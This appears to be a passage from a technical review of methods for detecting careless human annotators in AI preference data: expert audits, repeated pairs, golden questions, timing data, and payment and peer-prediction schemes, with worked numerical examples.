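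Clients could estimate how common careless annotation is by having experts check a random sample of the comparisons they paid for, with no time limit. The experts would look for mistakes that should have settled the choice, such as an invented source or code that doesn't run, and count how often the annotator still picked the worse response. With 1,000 such pairs, they could measure an error rate of 10% to within about two percentage points. Some annotators would have read carefully but lacked the time or knowledge to find the mistake, so clients would also need records of how long each annotator spent and what they opened. The best source on covert chatbot use may be the monitoring software that some vendors already require. A lawsuit in Texas alleges that Mercor watches contractors' screens with a program called Insightful, according to Infobae. If so, Mercor may be able to count how often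 contractors had a chatbot open during a comparison.

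## Telling careless labels from honest disagreement

Suppose a client notices that one annotator often disagrees with everyone else. The annotator may be guessing, or may read every word and prefer shorter answers than most people do. The client can't tell which from a single label per pair, and has to buy more labels, include questions with known answers, or look at how the annotator works. Any of these methods can still lead the client to dismiss an honest dissenter or keep a careless annotator.

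### Expert audits

In an expert audit, a manager or senior annotator labels a random sample of an annotator's comparisons again, and the client counts how often the two agree. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues work out how often that should happen if the annotator judges a share η of the comparisons with care and flips a coin on the rest:

agreement = (1 + cη) / 2

Here c measures how clear the comparisons are to both the annotator and the expert. For a single pair it equals 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2), where p is the chance that a careful annotator picks response 1 and pₑ is the chance that the expert does. The client averages this over all the pairs. If everyone would always pick the same response in each pair, c is 1. If careful annotators would split evenly on every pair, c is 0 and the audit can't distinguish them from annotators who guess at random, because both agree with the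 expert half the time.

Suppose that on every pair, 80% of careful people, experts included, prefer the same response. Then c is 4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.36. A fully committed annotator agrees with the expert 68% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons agrees 64.4% of the time. The client needs about 1,870 audited labels to tell the two apart with at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing the careful annotator and at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the other. An annotator who produces 1,000 comparisons a week, the figure Liu and colleagues use as an example, would need nearly two weeks to make that many, and the expert would have to redo all of them.

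Much of the difficulty comes from the expert's own taste. If the client knew which response most careful people preferred on each pair, about 530 labels would be enough. Liu and colleagues calculated a lower limit for four preference datasets, assuming the auditor knows exactly how careful people would divide on every pair. On three of them (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), the auditor would need roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, would take far fewer, because most of its pairs have a clear winner. Real auditors don't know how careful people would divide, so they would need more labels. As Liu and colleagues point out, a client who can afford that many expert labels could hire the experts as annotators instead, but would then need a way to check them.

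The client also has to know c to turn an agreement rate into a commitment level, and c is different for an annotator whose tastes differ from the expert's. A careful annotator might agree with the expert only 60% of the time because the annotator prefers plainer answers. A client who assumes that c is 0.36 will then calculate a commitment level of 0.56 and wrongly conclude that the annotator guessed on 44% of the comparisons.

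The audit can also overestimate how careful annotators are. In OpenAI's early summarization project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which gives a c of 0.46 if they were all fully committed. The annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The formula then gives the annotators a commitment level of 1.17, which is impossible because the level is the share of comparisons judged with care. OpenAI had kept annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers, so the audit would have measured their similarity to the researchers as well as their diligence.

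### Showing the same pair twice

Liu and colleagues propose a different check, in which the client shows annotators some of their pairs again and compares the two answers. An unusual taste no longer counts against anyone, because annotators only have to agree with themselves, and the client doesn't need an expert. Under this self-consistency check,

agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ) / 2

where δ stands for a careful annotator's own wavering. Someone who judges a pair with care both times gives different answers with probability δ/2.

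If δ is 0.1, an annotator who is careful on every pair gives the same answer on 95% of the repeated pairs, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs does so on 86%. The client can tell them apart with about 110 repeats, at the same 5% error rates as before. For someone who makes 1,000 comparisons a week, that is 11% more work.

Asking annotators to label the same comparisons twice can also separate groups whose one-off labels look identical. For example, a careful group may split 68 to 32, and a half-careless group may show the same split even though it would split 80 to 20 if it read everything. Careful annotators with settled tastes would nearly always repeat their labels, while annotators with a commitment level of 0.6 would do so only about 80% of the time.

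This advantage depends heavily on δ. In one set of calculations, Liu and colleagues set it at 0.02, so that a careful annotator changes their mind on only 1% of repeated pairs. But in the small test, ten people judged pairs again after three days and changed 32% of their answers. If they were careful both times, δ was 0.64. The table shows how many labels the client needs to tell full commitment from a commitment level of 0.8.

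| Check | Assumption about careful people | Agreement at η = 1 | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit | 80% prefer the same response | 68.0% | 64.4% | 1,870 |
| Expert audit | 95% prefer the same response | 90.5% | 82.4% | 190 |
| Repeated pairs | they change 5% of their answers | 95.0% | 86.0% | 110 |
| Repeated pairs | they change 32% of their answers | 68.0% | 64.4% | 1,870 |

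The top and bottom rows match because someone who leans 80% toward one response, and decides afresh each time, agrees with their earlier self exactly as often as with another person who has the same leaning. Liu and colleagues show that repeats are more informative than an audit when 1 − δ is larger than c, which means that repeats help when people disagree with each other but not with themselves. If annotators often have no settled preference, as survey research on non-attitudes suggests, they will disagree with themselves too. A client who assumed a δ of 0.1 and saw 68% agreement would calculate that the annotators had guessed on 60% of the pairs, even though they may have read every response in full.

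Showing the pair again sooner would give annotators less time to change their opinion, but it would also make them more likely to remember their answer. Someone who guessed on Monday morning and recognizes the pair that afternoon can repeat the guess without reading the responses.

The formula also assumes that an annotator is either careful both times they label a pair or careless both times. If lapses come at random, an annotator with a commitment level of 0.8 is careful both times on only 64% of pairs, and their agreement falls to 79% instead of 86%. This makes carelessness easier to notice, but a client who uses the formula will overestimate it, because the formula converts 79% agreement into a commitment level of 0.64 instead of 0.8.

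A more serious problem with repeating items is that an annotator who always picks the longer response will pass, giving the same answer every time without reading either response. Swapping the positions of the two responses catches annotators who always click on the left, because they will contradict themselves on every repeat, but it doesn't catch those who follow a rule about length, formatting or confident tone. Annotators who paste both responses into a chatbot will probably be more consistent than those who think for themselves.

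### Golden questions

An audit is expensive partly because the expert labels each annotator's pairs separately. If many annotators answer the same pairs, the expert only has to label them once, and if those pairs have obvious answers, each one gives more evidence of whether an annotator is careful. Clients therefore mix such pairs into ordinary work as golden questions. Suppose careful annotators get 99% of them right. Someone who guesses on a fifth of them will get about 89% right, and just under 60 golden questions are enough to tell the two apart at the same error rates as before.

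In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for choosing golden questions. The answers should be certain, since an answer marked wrong on a debatable question may be an honest opinion. The questions should also match the rest of the work in format and kind of material. Otherwise, annotators can recognize the golden questions, answer only those carefully, and skim the rest.

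To find candidates for golden questions in a large dataset, Liu and colleagues take the pairs whose winner a reward model predicts with the most certainty. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's pick matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time among the 10% of pairs with the most certain predictions. They suggest having experts check the candidates before use. This seems necessary because if one in ten of the answer key's labels were wrong, a perfectly careful annotator would miss at least one of two golden questions 19% of the time.

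A reward model can also be confident for bad reasons. If it was trained on labels from annotators who favored long answers, it will tend to be most confident about pairs with a long, well-formatted winner. Golden questions selected for high confidence would then reward annotators for favoring the same kind of answer. An expert might not notice, because the longer answer may be better in each of those pairs. The client would need to include some pairs where the better response is shorter or plainer.

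Liu and colleagues compared their golden questions with a common kind of attention check, a sentence that tells the reader which option to select. They asked 90 annotators on Prolific to pick the safer of two responses in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the pairs had a very clear answer and served as the check. Half of the annotators saw these two pairs unchanged, as golden questions, and the other half saw them with an added instruction, such as "Please select Response 1 to receive the bonus." All the annotators knew that there would be an attention check and that a bonus worth half their base pay depended on it. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy by comparing annotators' choices with the dataset's labels.

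| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both golden questions right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair with a clear answer | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Same pair with an instruction added | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that real golden questions are better at identifying good annotators. This is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Each half had 45 annotators, and each annotator answered only seven other questions. The observed gap between the two differences is four points, but chance alone would typically move it by about five, even if as many annotators had failed as passed.

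The two kinds of question may also measure different things. An annotator with an unusual idea of what is safe will tend to miss a real golden question about safety, and some of the other seven questions too, however carefully they read. Failing to follow a written instruction has nothing to do with opinions about safety, so it is a clearer sign of not reading, though following it shows only that the annotator read that sentence.

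Two golden questions are also far too few to judge one person. An annotator who guesses on every pair gets both right a quarter of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs gets both right about 81% of the time. Annotators who failed the real golden questions still matched the dataset's labels on 81% of the other pairs, so a client who threw out all their work would lose mostly good labels. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred.

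A larger set of golden questions is also harder to recognize. They warn that having too few leaves a client open to attack, citing a 2018 study by Checco and colleagues on how workers can exploit golden questions. Suppose a client hires 100 annotators, gives each one different pairs, and mixes the same 50 golden questions into everybody's work. Annotators who compare notes will find exactly 50 pairs in common, and those are the golden questions. The client can make them harder to identify by replacing them often or by sending some ordinary pairs to several people.

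Even a secret set has a weakness, because a golden question needs a certain answer to be fair, and that certainty also makes it easy. Annotators who skim can still spot glaring mistakes. If their choices follow the flattened curve with a commitment level of 0.6, they will do so well on golden questions that a client who assumes they guess at random will estimate the level at about 0.9. Harder golden questions would be better at detecting skimming, but only if someone has verified the answers, for instance by checking a date or running the code. Careful annotators who lack the knowledge to find the mistake would also fail them.

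For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures and put errors in some of them. Participants caught 82% of the typing mistakes but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Someone who overlooks a typing mistake probably didn't look closely, but someone who misapplies a rule may have tried hard, even though the rules were on the screen.

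Beck and colleagues also found signs that participants were saving effort, without judging any individual. A random half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and that half rejected fewer figures. A client could use the same design on preference data, for example by requiring a random half of the annotators to write a reason only when they choose the response on the left. If that half chose the left response less often, some of them must have been avoiding the extra work. The client wouldn't know which ones, and avoiding work doesn't always make the labels worse. In the study, participants who had to type corrections let more errors through, but they wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower.

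### How long annotators take

Annotation platforms can easily record how long each task takes. Extremely short times are good evidence of carelessness, since nobody can read two 400-word responses in three seconds. The evidence on whether less extreme differences in time indicate carelessness is mixed, and little of it comes from preference comparisons.

In the emissions task, Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.04) between how long participants took and how accurate they were. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong. But when the researchers divided participants into four groups by speed and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions, the slower participants were more accurate. They missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. The two results may differ because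 some people leave the page open while they do something else. A few very long times can hide a pattern in a simple correlation but have little effect on a comparison of four groups.

Difficult items also take longer, so slow work can look worse, as probably happened in the mouse-tracking study of preference comparisons. To use time as a sign of care, a client should compare annotators on the same items, or at least on items of similar length and difficulty.

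Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students for about ten weeks as they labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine seconds by the sixth batch. People can get faster through practice as well as carelessness, and here the speedup didn't coincide with the drop in agreement. The largest increase in speed came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement dropped most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after the students' speed had leveled off. They also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

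Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest looking at runs of identical labels, which may mean that an annotator isn't paying attention. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, mostly because of two of the students. But even annotators who labeled every tweet correctly would produce runs averaging about 1.6 if the tweets came in random order and had the final dataset's mix of labels. A later batch with more neutral tweets would lengthen the runs. In preference comparisons with randomly placed responses, a careful annotator should produce runs averaging about two choices on the same side, so a client should look for runs well above that.

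The strongest predictor of agreement was whether the students had labeled a tweet at about the same time. Agreement was 0.98 on the 901 tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on the 2,148 tweets they labeled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. The labeling tool didn't show the students each other's answers, but students who labeled hundreds of tweets at the same time may have been sitting together and talking, which would also produce almost perfect agreement. The time between their labels also grew in later batches, when fatigue and end-of-term deadlines could have lowered agreement anyway.

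*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how hard it can be to judge whether a fast annotator was careless. Seven English and psychology students compared 60 pairs of short stories, choosing the better story overall and on five qualities such as empathy and authenticity. They agreed 53.9% of the time (an alpha of 0.07), barely more often than chance. The researchers attribute this to honest differences in taste, partly because the students took their time. Most did, but the fastest student spent a median of 108 seconds per pair. The two stories in a pair together had a little over 1,000 words, so this student read more than twice as fast as most adults while also answering six questions. The researchers kept the student's work because the student was an English major and professional reader who kept a steady pace.

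They also recalculated the results without each student in turn. Leaving out the fastest student changed the results by at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with up to 4.1 points for slower students. This is weak evidence that the fastest student was careful, because leaving out a student who answered at random would also change the results little. The students together preferred the newer reasoning models' stories 55.2% of the time, and leaving out someone who had flipped a coin on every pair would change that figure by only about one point. Leaving out a careful reader with strong and unusual tastes would change it more.

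The researchers' other evidence is somewhat better. For six of the seven students, choices on at least one of the five qualities matched the overall choice far more often than random answers would. These students weren't clicking at random, but someone who formed a quick impression and picked the same story six times would look even more consistent. The researchers also mention three pairs on which all seven students agreed. Seven coin flips would all match on about one pair in 60, so this doesn't add much.

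An audit couldn't have shown whether the students were careless or honestly disagreed. If all seven were fully committed, their agreement rate implies a c of about 0.08, and the client would need more than 40,000 audited labels to detect a student who guessed on a fifth of the pairs. Showing each student 20 or 30 of the pairs again would have been much more useful. If students agreed with themselves 90% of the time but with each other only 54%, they would almost certainly have different tastes, or at least different shortcuts.

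### Unpaid users

None of these checks suits the millions of people who choose between two responses while using a chatbot. The company can't plant golden questions, because users ask their own, and it can't make anyone answer twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes taking one response from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Users who read the responses should prefer the stronger model more than half the time, and users who click at random should choose it half the time. If μ is the chance that a careful user prefers the stronger model, the coin-flip formula with μ in place of p gives any user's chance of choosing the stronger model.

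With μ at 0.74, an attentive user who makes 50 comparisons will choose the stronger model about 37 times, and a user who always guesses will choose it about 25 times. The company can usually tell these two apart. But it would need about 950 comparisons from one person to tell whether they were always attentive or guessed on a fifth of the pairs.

Cai and Li estimate attention for all users together. Their algorithm starts with a rough guess at how attention varies across users and uses it to estimate each user's attention from their choices. It then revises the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The company has to know μ first, because it can't be inferred from the choices alone. For example, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or guessing on 80% of the pairs if μ is 1.

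They suggest measuring μ by having experts label a few tens of examples. With 50 examples, the estimate could easily be off by 0.06. If the company puts μ at 0.80 when it is really 0.74, every fully attentive user will appear to be guessing on a fifth of the pairs. The error matters less if the company only wants to rank users and drop the lowest-ranked.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the careful choices, and the rest were coin flips. The researchers then trained a language model on the choices, with and without those of the users who seemed least attentive, and measured how often its answers beat those of the starting model. They also filtered users by their true attention levels, which are known only in a simulation.

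| Models that wrote the responses | μ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, filtered by estimated attention | Win rate, filtered by true attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the same model wrote both responses, filtering didn't help, because attentive and careless users alike chose each response half the time. When one model is much worse than the other, Cai and Li note that training can suffer because the losing responses are too weak, and the company would have to keep showing users the worse model's answers.

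The simulation leaves out honest disagreement, the hardest part of the problem, because all the careful users had the same tastes and all the careless ones chose at random. A real user who wants brief answers may sincerely prefer the weaker model. Another may ask only simple questions, which both models answer equally well, and will seem to be guessing. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by the kinds of questions they ask, which would help with simple questions but not with differences in taste. If the stronger model writes longer answers, users who always pick the longer one will appear the most attentive.

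## Payment rules meant to reward careful comparisons

A client can tie pay to any of these checks to give annotators a reason to be careful. The money has to outweigh what they would gain by skimming, and the amount needed depends on how well the check separates careful work from skimmed work.

### How large a bonus has to be

The annotator in the earlier example earns $0.60 per comparison and needs four minutes to read carefully or one to skim. A batch of 100 takes 6 hours and 40 minutes to read carefully and 1 hour and 40 minutes to skim. Careful reading therefore takes five hours longer, worth $45 if the annotator values an hour at $9. The $60 in base pay doesn't compensate for this extra time, because annotators who skim receive it too.

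Now the client adds a bonus for passing a check, which careful annotators pass 95% of the time and skimmers pass 40% of the time. Care raises the chance of a bonus by 55 percentage points, so it is worth the trouble only if 55% of the bonus comes to at least $45. The bonus has to be at least $82, which is more than the base pay. In general,

minimum bonus = cost of care / (careful pass rate − skimming pass rate)

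If the check relies on easy questions and skimmers pass it 80% of the time, the minimum rises to $300. If they pass only 10% of the time, it falls to $53.

The required bonus depends on the $9 as much as on the pass rates. An annotator with an unlimited supply of unchecked $0.60 comparisons could spend the five hours skimming 300 more and earn $180, so the bonus would have to be $327.

With a $60 base and an $82 bonus, a careful annotator earns about $138 on average for time worth $60. If the client cut the base to zero, the average would still be $78, and bringing it down to $60 would mean charging annotators about $18 to start work. With a better check that skimmers pass only 10% of the time, a base of $10 and a bonus of $53 are enough, and careful annotators earn $60 on average.

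### The company's problem in symbols

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues treat this as a principal-agent problem. The company (the principal) announces a payment rule, and the annotator (the agent) responds by choosing a commitment level η. The company can't simply pay by how well the trained model performs, because it trains the model on many people's labels mixed together. Its payoff is

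μ(η) − w

where μ(η) is the value of labels made at that commitment level and w is the pay. The annotator's payoff is still G(w) − E(η), the value of the pay minus the cost of the effort. The company wants the rule with the highest average payoff for itself, subject to two constraints:

- Participation: the annotator's average payoff is at least U₀, which is what they would get by turning the work down.
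- Incentive: the annotator chooses whichever η gives them the highest average payoff under the rule.

In the example, the participation constraint requires average pay of $60 for careful work, and the incentive constraint requires a bonus of $82.

A company that could see η would only have to satisfy the participation constraint. It would name a commitment level and pay just enough to make the work worth accepting, which is G⁻¹(E(η) + U₀). It wouldn't necessarily ask for full commitment. With the formulas in Liu and colleagues' main simulation, the best level is about 0.94, because beyond that the extra pay would exceed the value of the extra care. They judge a payment rule by its loss, meaning how much worse the company does under the rule than if it could see η.

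### Why effort sinks toward the pass mark

Liu and colleagues prove how fast this loss shrinks as the number of checked items, n, grows. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a pass-or-fail bonus, and to 1/n with pay that rises linearly with the score. They also show that no payment rule can improve on the 1/n rate. Going from 100 checked items to 400 cuts the loss to about 44% of its former size under a bonus, and to 25% under linear pay. These rates are for large n and don't determine which rule loses less with 30 checked items.

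The loss arises because a careful annotator sometimes fails the check through bad luck, and someone who dislikes risk will want extra pay to accept that possibility. Checking more items should make these failures rarer, and they would become rare extremely fast if the annotator's effort never changed. But annotators who know they are almost certain to pass can read a little less and still expect to pass.

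A calculation for normally distributed scores, from the golden-questions paper by Liu and colleagues, shows how this works. Say the bonus is $82, the pass mark is a measured commitment level of 0.6, and going from no care to full care costs $45, at an even rate. Each checked item measures the annotator's commitment with a standard deviation of 0.6, which is about how noisy an easy golden question is for someone who reads 80% of the time. The annotator then does best by choosing these levels:

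| Items checked | Commitment level chosen | Chance of missing the bonus | Chance of missing it at a constant 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.83 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0.73 | 1.3% | 0.007% |
| 400 | 0.68 | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 0.1% | practically zero |

With 100 checked items, an annotator who drops from 0.83 to 0.73 saves about $4.20 in effort and loses about $1 in expected bonus. The company can raise the pass mark to keep the commitment level at 0.83, but the annotator will still settle just above the new mark and take the risk shown in the third column.

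The $82 calculation avoided this complication because it assumed only two choices, reading everything or skimming everything. Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed in 2023 that when effort has only a few levels, the loss from a bonus shrinks exponentially as n grows. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators can choose any level in between.

Linear pay has no pass mark, so annotators can't aim to do just enough to pass. Every checked item changes the pay a little, and the luck averages out. To make care worth $45, the client has to multiply the annotator's score by at least $90/c, where c measures how strongly the score responds to commitment. The client then subtracts a fixed amount to bring average pay back to $60. With an expert audit and a c of 0.36, the multiplier is $250. If 50 comparisons are audited, luck alone moves a fully careful annotator's pay by about $16 in a typical batch. With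 repeated pairs and a c of 0.9, the multiplier is $100 and luck moves the pay by about $3. An audit would need nearly 29 times as many checked items to match that. A better check therefore makes the payment rule work better, but repeated pairs lose their advantage if careful annotators often change their minds.

### What the theorems assume

These results depend on annotators being risk-averse. If they cared only about their average pay, the right linear rule would do as well as perfect observation, even with only one item checked. That assumption may be close to true for someone who does dozens of $60 batches, but it probably isn't for someone who depends on the next payment.

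The company also has to know how much the annotator values money, how burdensome they find effort, what else they could be doing and how informative the check is. Mistakes about these matter less under a pass mark than under linear pay. Liu and colleagues count this against linear pay, which gives the company weaker control over effort. In the example with 100 checked items, an annotator who finds care 25% more burdensome than the company assumed lowers their commitment level by less than 0.01, because they would lose the bonus if they fell below the mark. Under linear pay, the same mistake lowers a planned commitment level of 0.8 to 0.64 if the burden of each further point of care is proportional to the level already reached. But a pass mark can also fail abruptly, because an annotator who would need more than about $110 to make up for the effort of full care does best to give up on the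 bonus and read nothing.

The most doubtful assumption is that effort has only one dimension, because annotators can take shortcuts instead of answering at random. Suppose the client pays $100 times the share of repeated pairs on which an annotator gives the same answer. A careful annotator who changes their answer on 5% of them gets $95. Someone who always picks the longer response gets $100 and saves $45 worth of time, so the rule rewards annotators for not reading the responses. The golden-questions paper states its theorem for effort with several dimensions, but its proof covers one direction at a time and assumes this is enough. It isn't obvious that a single pass mark could stop an annotator from substituting one kind of effort for another.

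The model also fixes the number of comparisons, so an annotator who skims saves time but can't use it to earn more from the same client. It assumes that annotators can't recognize the checks.

Hao and Duan (2024) study a different problem, in which annotators misreport their preferences to steer the model toward what they want. These annotators may read every word, and paying them for effort wouldn't stop the misreporting because they aren't trying to avoid work.

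### Paying people by how their answers fit together

Each of these rules relies on an answer key, an expert or a second look at the same pair. Peer prediction needs none of the three and bases each person's pay on how their answers relate to other people's.

The simplest rule pays annotators for agreeing with each other. It has two flaws. An annotator who prefers short answers, but knows that most people prefer long ones, earns more by lying. And if everyone always clicks on the left, everyone earns the maximum. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh addressed the second flaw by rewarding annotators for agreeing on the same question and penalizing them when their answers to different questions match, so someone who always gives the same answer gains and loses equally. But their scheme treats questions as unrelated, and comparisons often are related. If A beats B and B beats C, then A will probably beat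 C.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn that connection into a payment rule. Say there are three responses to one prompt. Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cleo compares C with A. Write each answer as +1 if the annotator picks the response named first in their pair, and −1 otherwise. Ana's pay is

(Ana × Ben) − (Ana × Cleo)

She gains when her answer has the same sign as Ben's and loses when it has the same sign as Cleo's. The possible results are:

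| Ben prefers | Cleo prefers | Ana's pay if she picks A | Ana's pay if she picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | A over C | +2 | −2 |
| B over C | C over A | −2 | +2 |
| C over B | C over A | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | A over C | 0 | 0 |

Ana's answer affects her pay only when Ben's and Cleo's answers together rank C between A and B. She then gains 2 if her answer agrees with that ranking, and loses 2 if it creates a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

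Ana earns more by being honest because her opinion is evidence about the responses. If she prefers A to B, then A is more likely to be good and B to be poor, so other people are more likely to put A above C and C above B. Suppose careful readers pick the better response 70% of the time when the two are next to each other in quality, and 80% of the time when one is the best of the three and the other the worst. If Ben and Cleo are honest and every ranking of the three responses is equally likely, Ana earns an average of 0.21 units per comparison by being honest, earns nothing by guessing, and loses 0.21 by reporting the opposite of her opinion.

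Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being dishonest when everyone else is honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more. The equilibrium in which everyone reports the opposite of their opinion pays the same.

Their model assumes that reading takes no effort, so the theorem covers only whether people report what they think. Adding a cost of care of $0.45 per comparison to the example gives a rough idea of the stakes. A unit would have to be worth at least $2.11 to cover that cost, and Ana would win or lose $4.22 on nearly half of her comparisons. Over a batch of 100, careful work would earn her an extra $45 on average, give or take about $28 due to luck. Averaging her pay over several pairs of colleagues would reduce that variation.

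### What the rule requires of annotators and data

The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people prefer A to B more than half the time and B to C more than half the time, they prefer A to C more often than they prefer A to B or B to C. The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies this condition, so a developer who fits an ordinary reward model has already assumed it.

Annotators must also be alike beforehand, meaning that the likely answer to a comparison doesn't depend on who makes it. Chen and colleagues think this is reasonable for judging the quality of language models' outputs, but less so for polarized subjects such as politics. In their example, some phone buyers want the newest technology and others want something cheap and stable. Someone from the first group whose pay depends on two people from the second may do better by misreporting. The same problem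 can arise between annotators who want short answers and those who want thorough ones, so the condition seems doubtful for much preference data too.

The rule also requires at least three responses per prompt, with different people comparing the different pairs. Many datasets have only two responses. Rankings like those for InstructGPT would supply many sets of three, but one person ranked each whole set. Chen and colleagues show that a client can complete any list of comparisons by adding others, making it at most six times as long.

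They tested the rule on existing data, including people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They chose 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than 300 seconds on their rankings and had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan, partly to avoid serious violations of transitivity. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other people at random, calculated her pay, and averaged the result over 100 draws. More than 75% of the women would have earned a positive amount with their real answers, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. A woman who answered at random while the others were honest would also have tended to earn less.

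The idea also extends to social networks, where friends tend to have similar tastes. The payment rule rewards people for agreeing with a friend and charges them for agreeing with a stranger. One test used data on whether each of 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm listened to Lady Gaga. Honest answers would have earned 0.37 units on average, and random ones almost nothing.

Nobody in either dataset was working under this payment rule, so the tests show what honest annotators would have earned, but they can't show whether the rule makes annotators honest. Random answers are also an easy baseline to beat, and annotators who want to avoid reading have better strategies than answering at random.

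### Shortcuts that everyone can see

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all pick the longer response without reading anything. Choices based on length never form a circle, so Ana never loses. She gains 2 units when response C has the middle length, which happens a third of the time. She earns 0.67 units on average, more than three times what she earned by reading honestly, and without the effort. If length has nothing to do with quality, she has no reason to start reading honestly while the other two go by length, because she would then earn nothing on average.

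This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' theorem, because each annotator in their model learns only one thing about a pair, their own opinion of it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, had already objected to that assumption in earlier schemes. In their main example, students grade each other's essays, and every student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance.

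In their proof, a payment rule based only on people's reports, and set without knowing how careful judgments are distributed, can't distinguish those judgments from an easy cue that produces the same pattern of reports. It therefore has to pay the same for both. Everyone is then better off using the cue, because it takes no effort. So for any such rule, there are situations in which all the annotators would prefer the careless equilibrium to the honest one.

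Gao and colleagues also consider the case where a trusted evaluator can judge some of the work. One option is to compare a random share of an annotator's answers with the trusted ones and use peer prediction for the rest. A simpler option is to pay for a match on the checked answers and a flat amount for everything else. They prove that, under fairly natural conditions and for every applicable peer prediction scheme they knew of, the simpler option needs no more checks than the combined one, even though peer prediction draws on extra information. The simpler option also gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty is each person's best choice whatever the others do.

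The running example shows why. A careful annotator matches the expert 68% of the time, and one who goes by length matches 50% of the time, if length is unrelated to quality. The client pays $25 for each match on a checked comparison and a flat rate for the rest. Checking a share p of the work makes care worthwhile if

p × 0.18 × $25 ≥ $0.45

so the client has to check 10% of the comparisons. Now replace the flat rate with Chen and colleagues' rule at $2.11 a unit. An annotator who stops going by length now gives up about $1.41 on every unchecked comparison, on top of the cost of reading. The client would have to check about 26% of the comparisons before honest reading paid the group better than the shared shortcut, and about 31% before one person could gain by breaking away.

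Gao and colleagues ignore the cost of the rewards because they had grades and virtual points in mind, but a client paying cash can't ignore it. At $25 per match and 10% checked, a careful annotator collects about $170 in rewards for a batch that takes $60 worth of their time. The client could check 2% and pay $125 per match, but the average cost would stay the same and the annotator's earnings would depend more on luck. A spot check also rewards agreement with the expert, so an annotator with unusual tastes earns more by guessing what the expert would say. That is acceptable if the expert is catching false claims, but much less so if the client wants to know what people like.

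### Replies to the objection

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may have better-paying equilibria in which annotators follow different strategies from one another, but consider them unlikely because they would take complex coordination. This doesn't answer Gao and colleagues' objection, because picking the longer response is a single strategy that everyone can follow without discussion.

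Another option is to anchor peer prediction to a few trusted judgments. De Alfaro and colleagues proposed this in 2015, also for grading. They arrange students in layers. Trusted graders check the top layer, and students in each lower layer earn rewards for matching those in the layer above. If the top layer is honest, the next layer does best by being honest too, and so on down. This rules out an equilibrium based on a cue that takes little effort to judge. Gao and colleagues note that every student has to know which layer they are in. In annotation, the client would also need enough people to judge the same pairs, but many clients buy only one label for each.

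*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) fixes a different weakness in earlier schemes. (This is not the Zhang of *Diverging Preferences*.) Those schemes make honesty the best way to get a high average score, but clients often pay a bonus for scores above a cutoff. Annotators then care about their chance of clearing the cutoff, and honesty may not maximize that chance.

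One well-known scheme gives an annotator, Alice, a point when she agrees with another annotator, Bob, on a question, and takes a point away when her answer to that question matches his answer to a different one. If they both answer the same two questions, both answers are equally common, and honest annotators agree 70% of the time, an honest Alice has a 4.5% chance of getting the lowest possible total, −2 points. She can avoid that score entirely by giving the same answer to both questions without reading them. This lowers her average score, but if the client dismisses only annotators with the lowest possible score, it also removes her risk of being dismissed.

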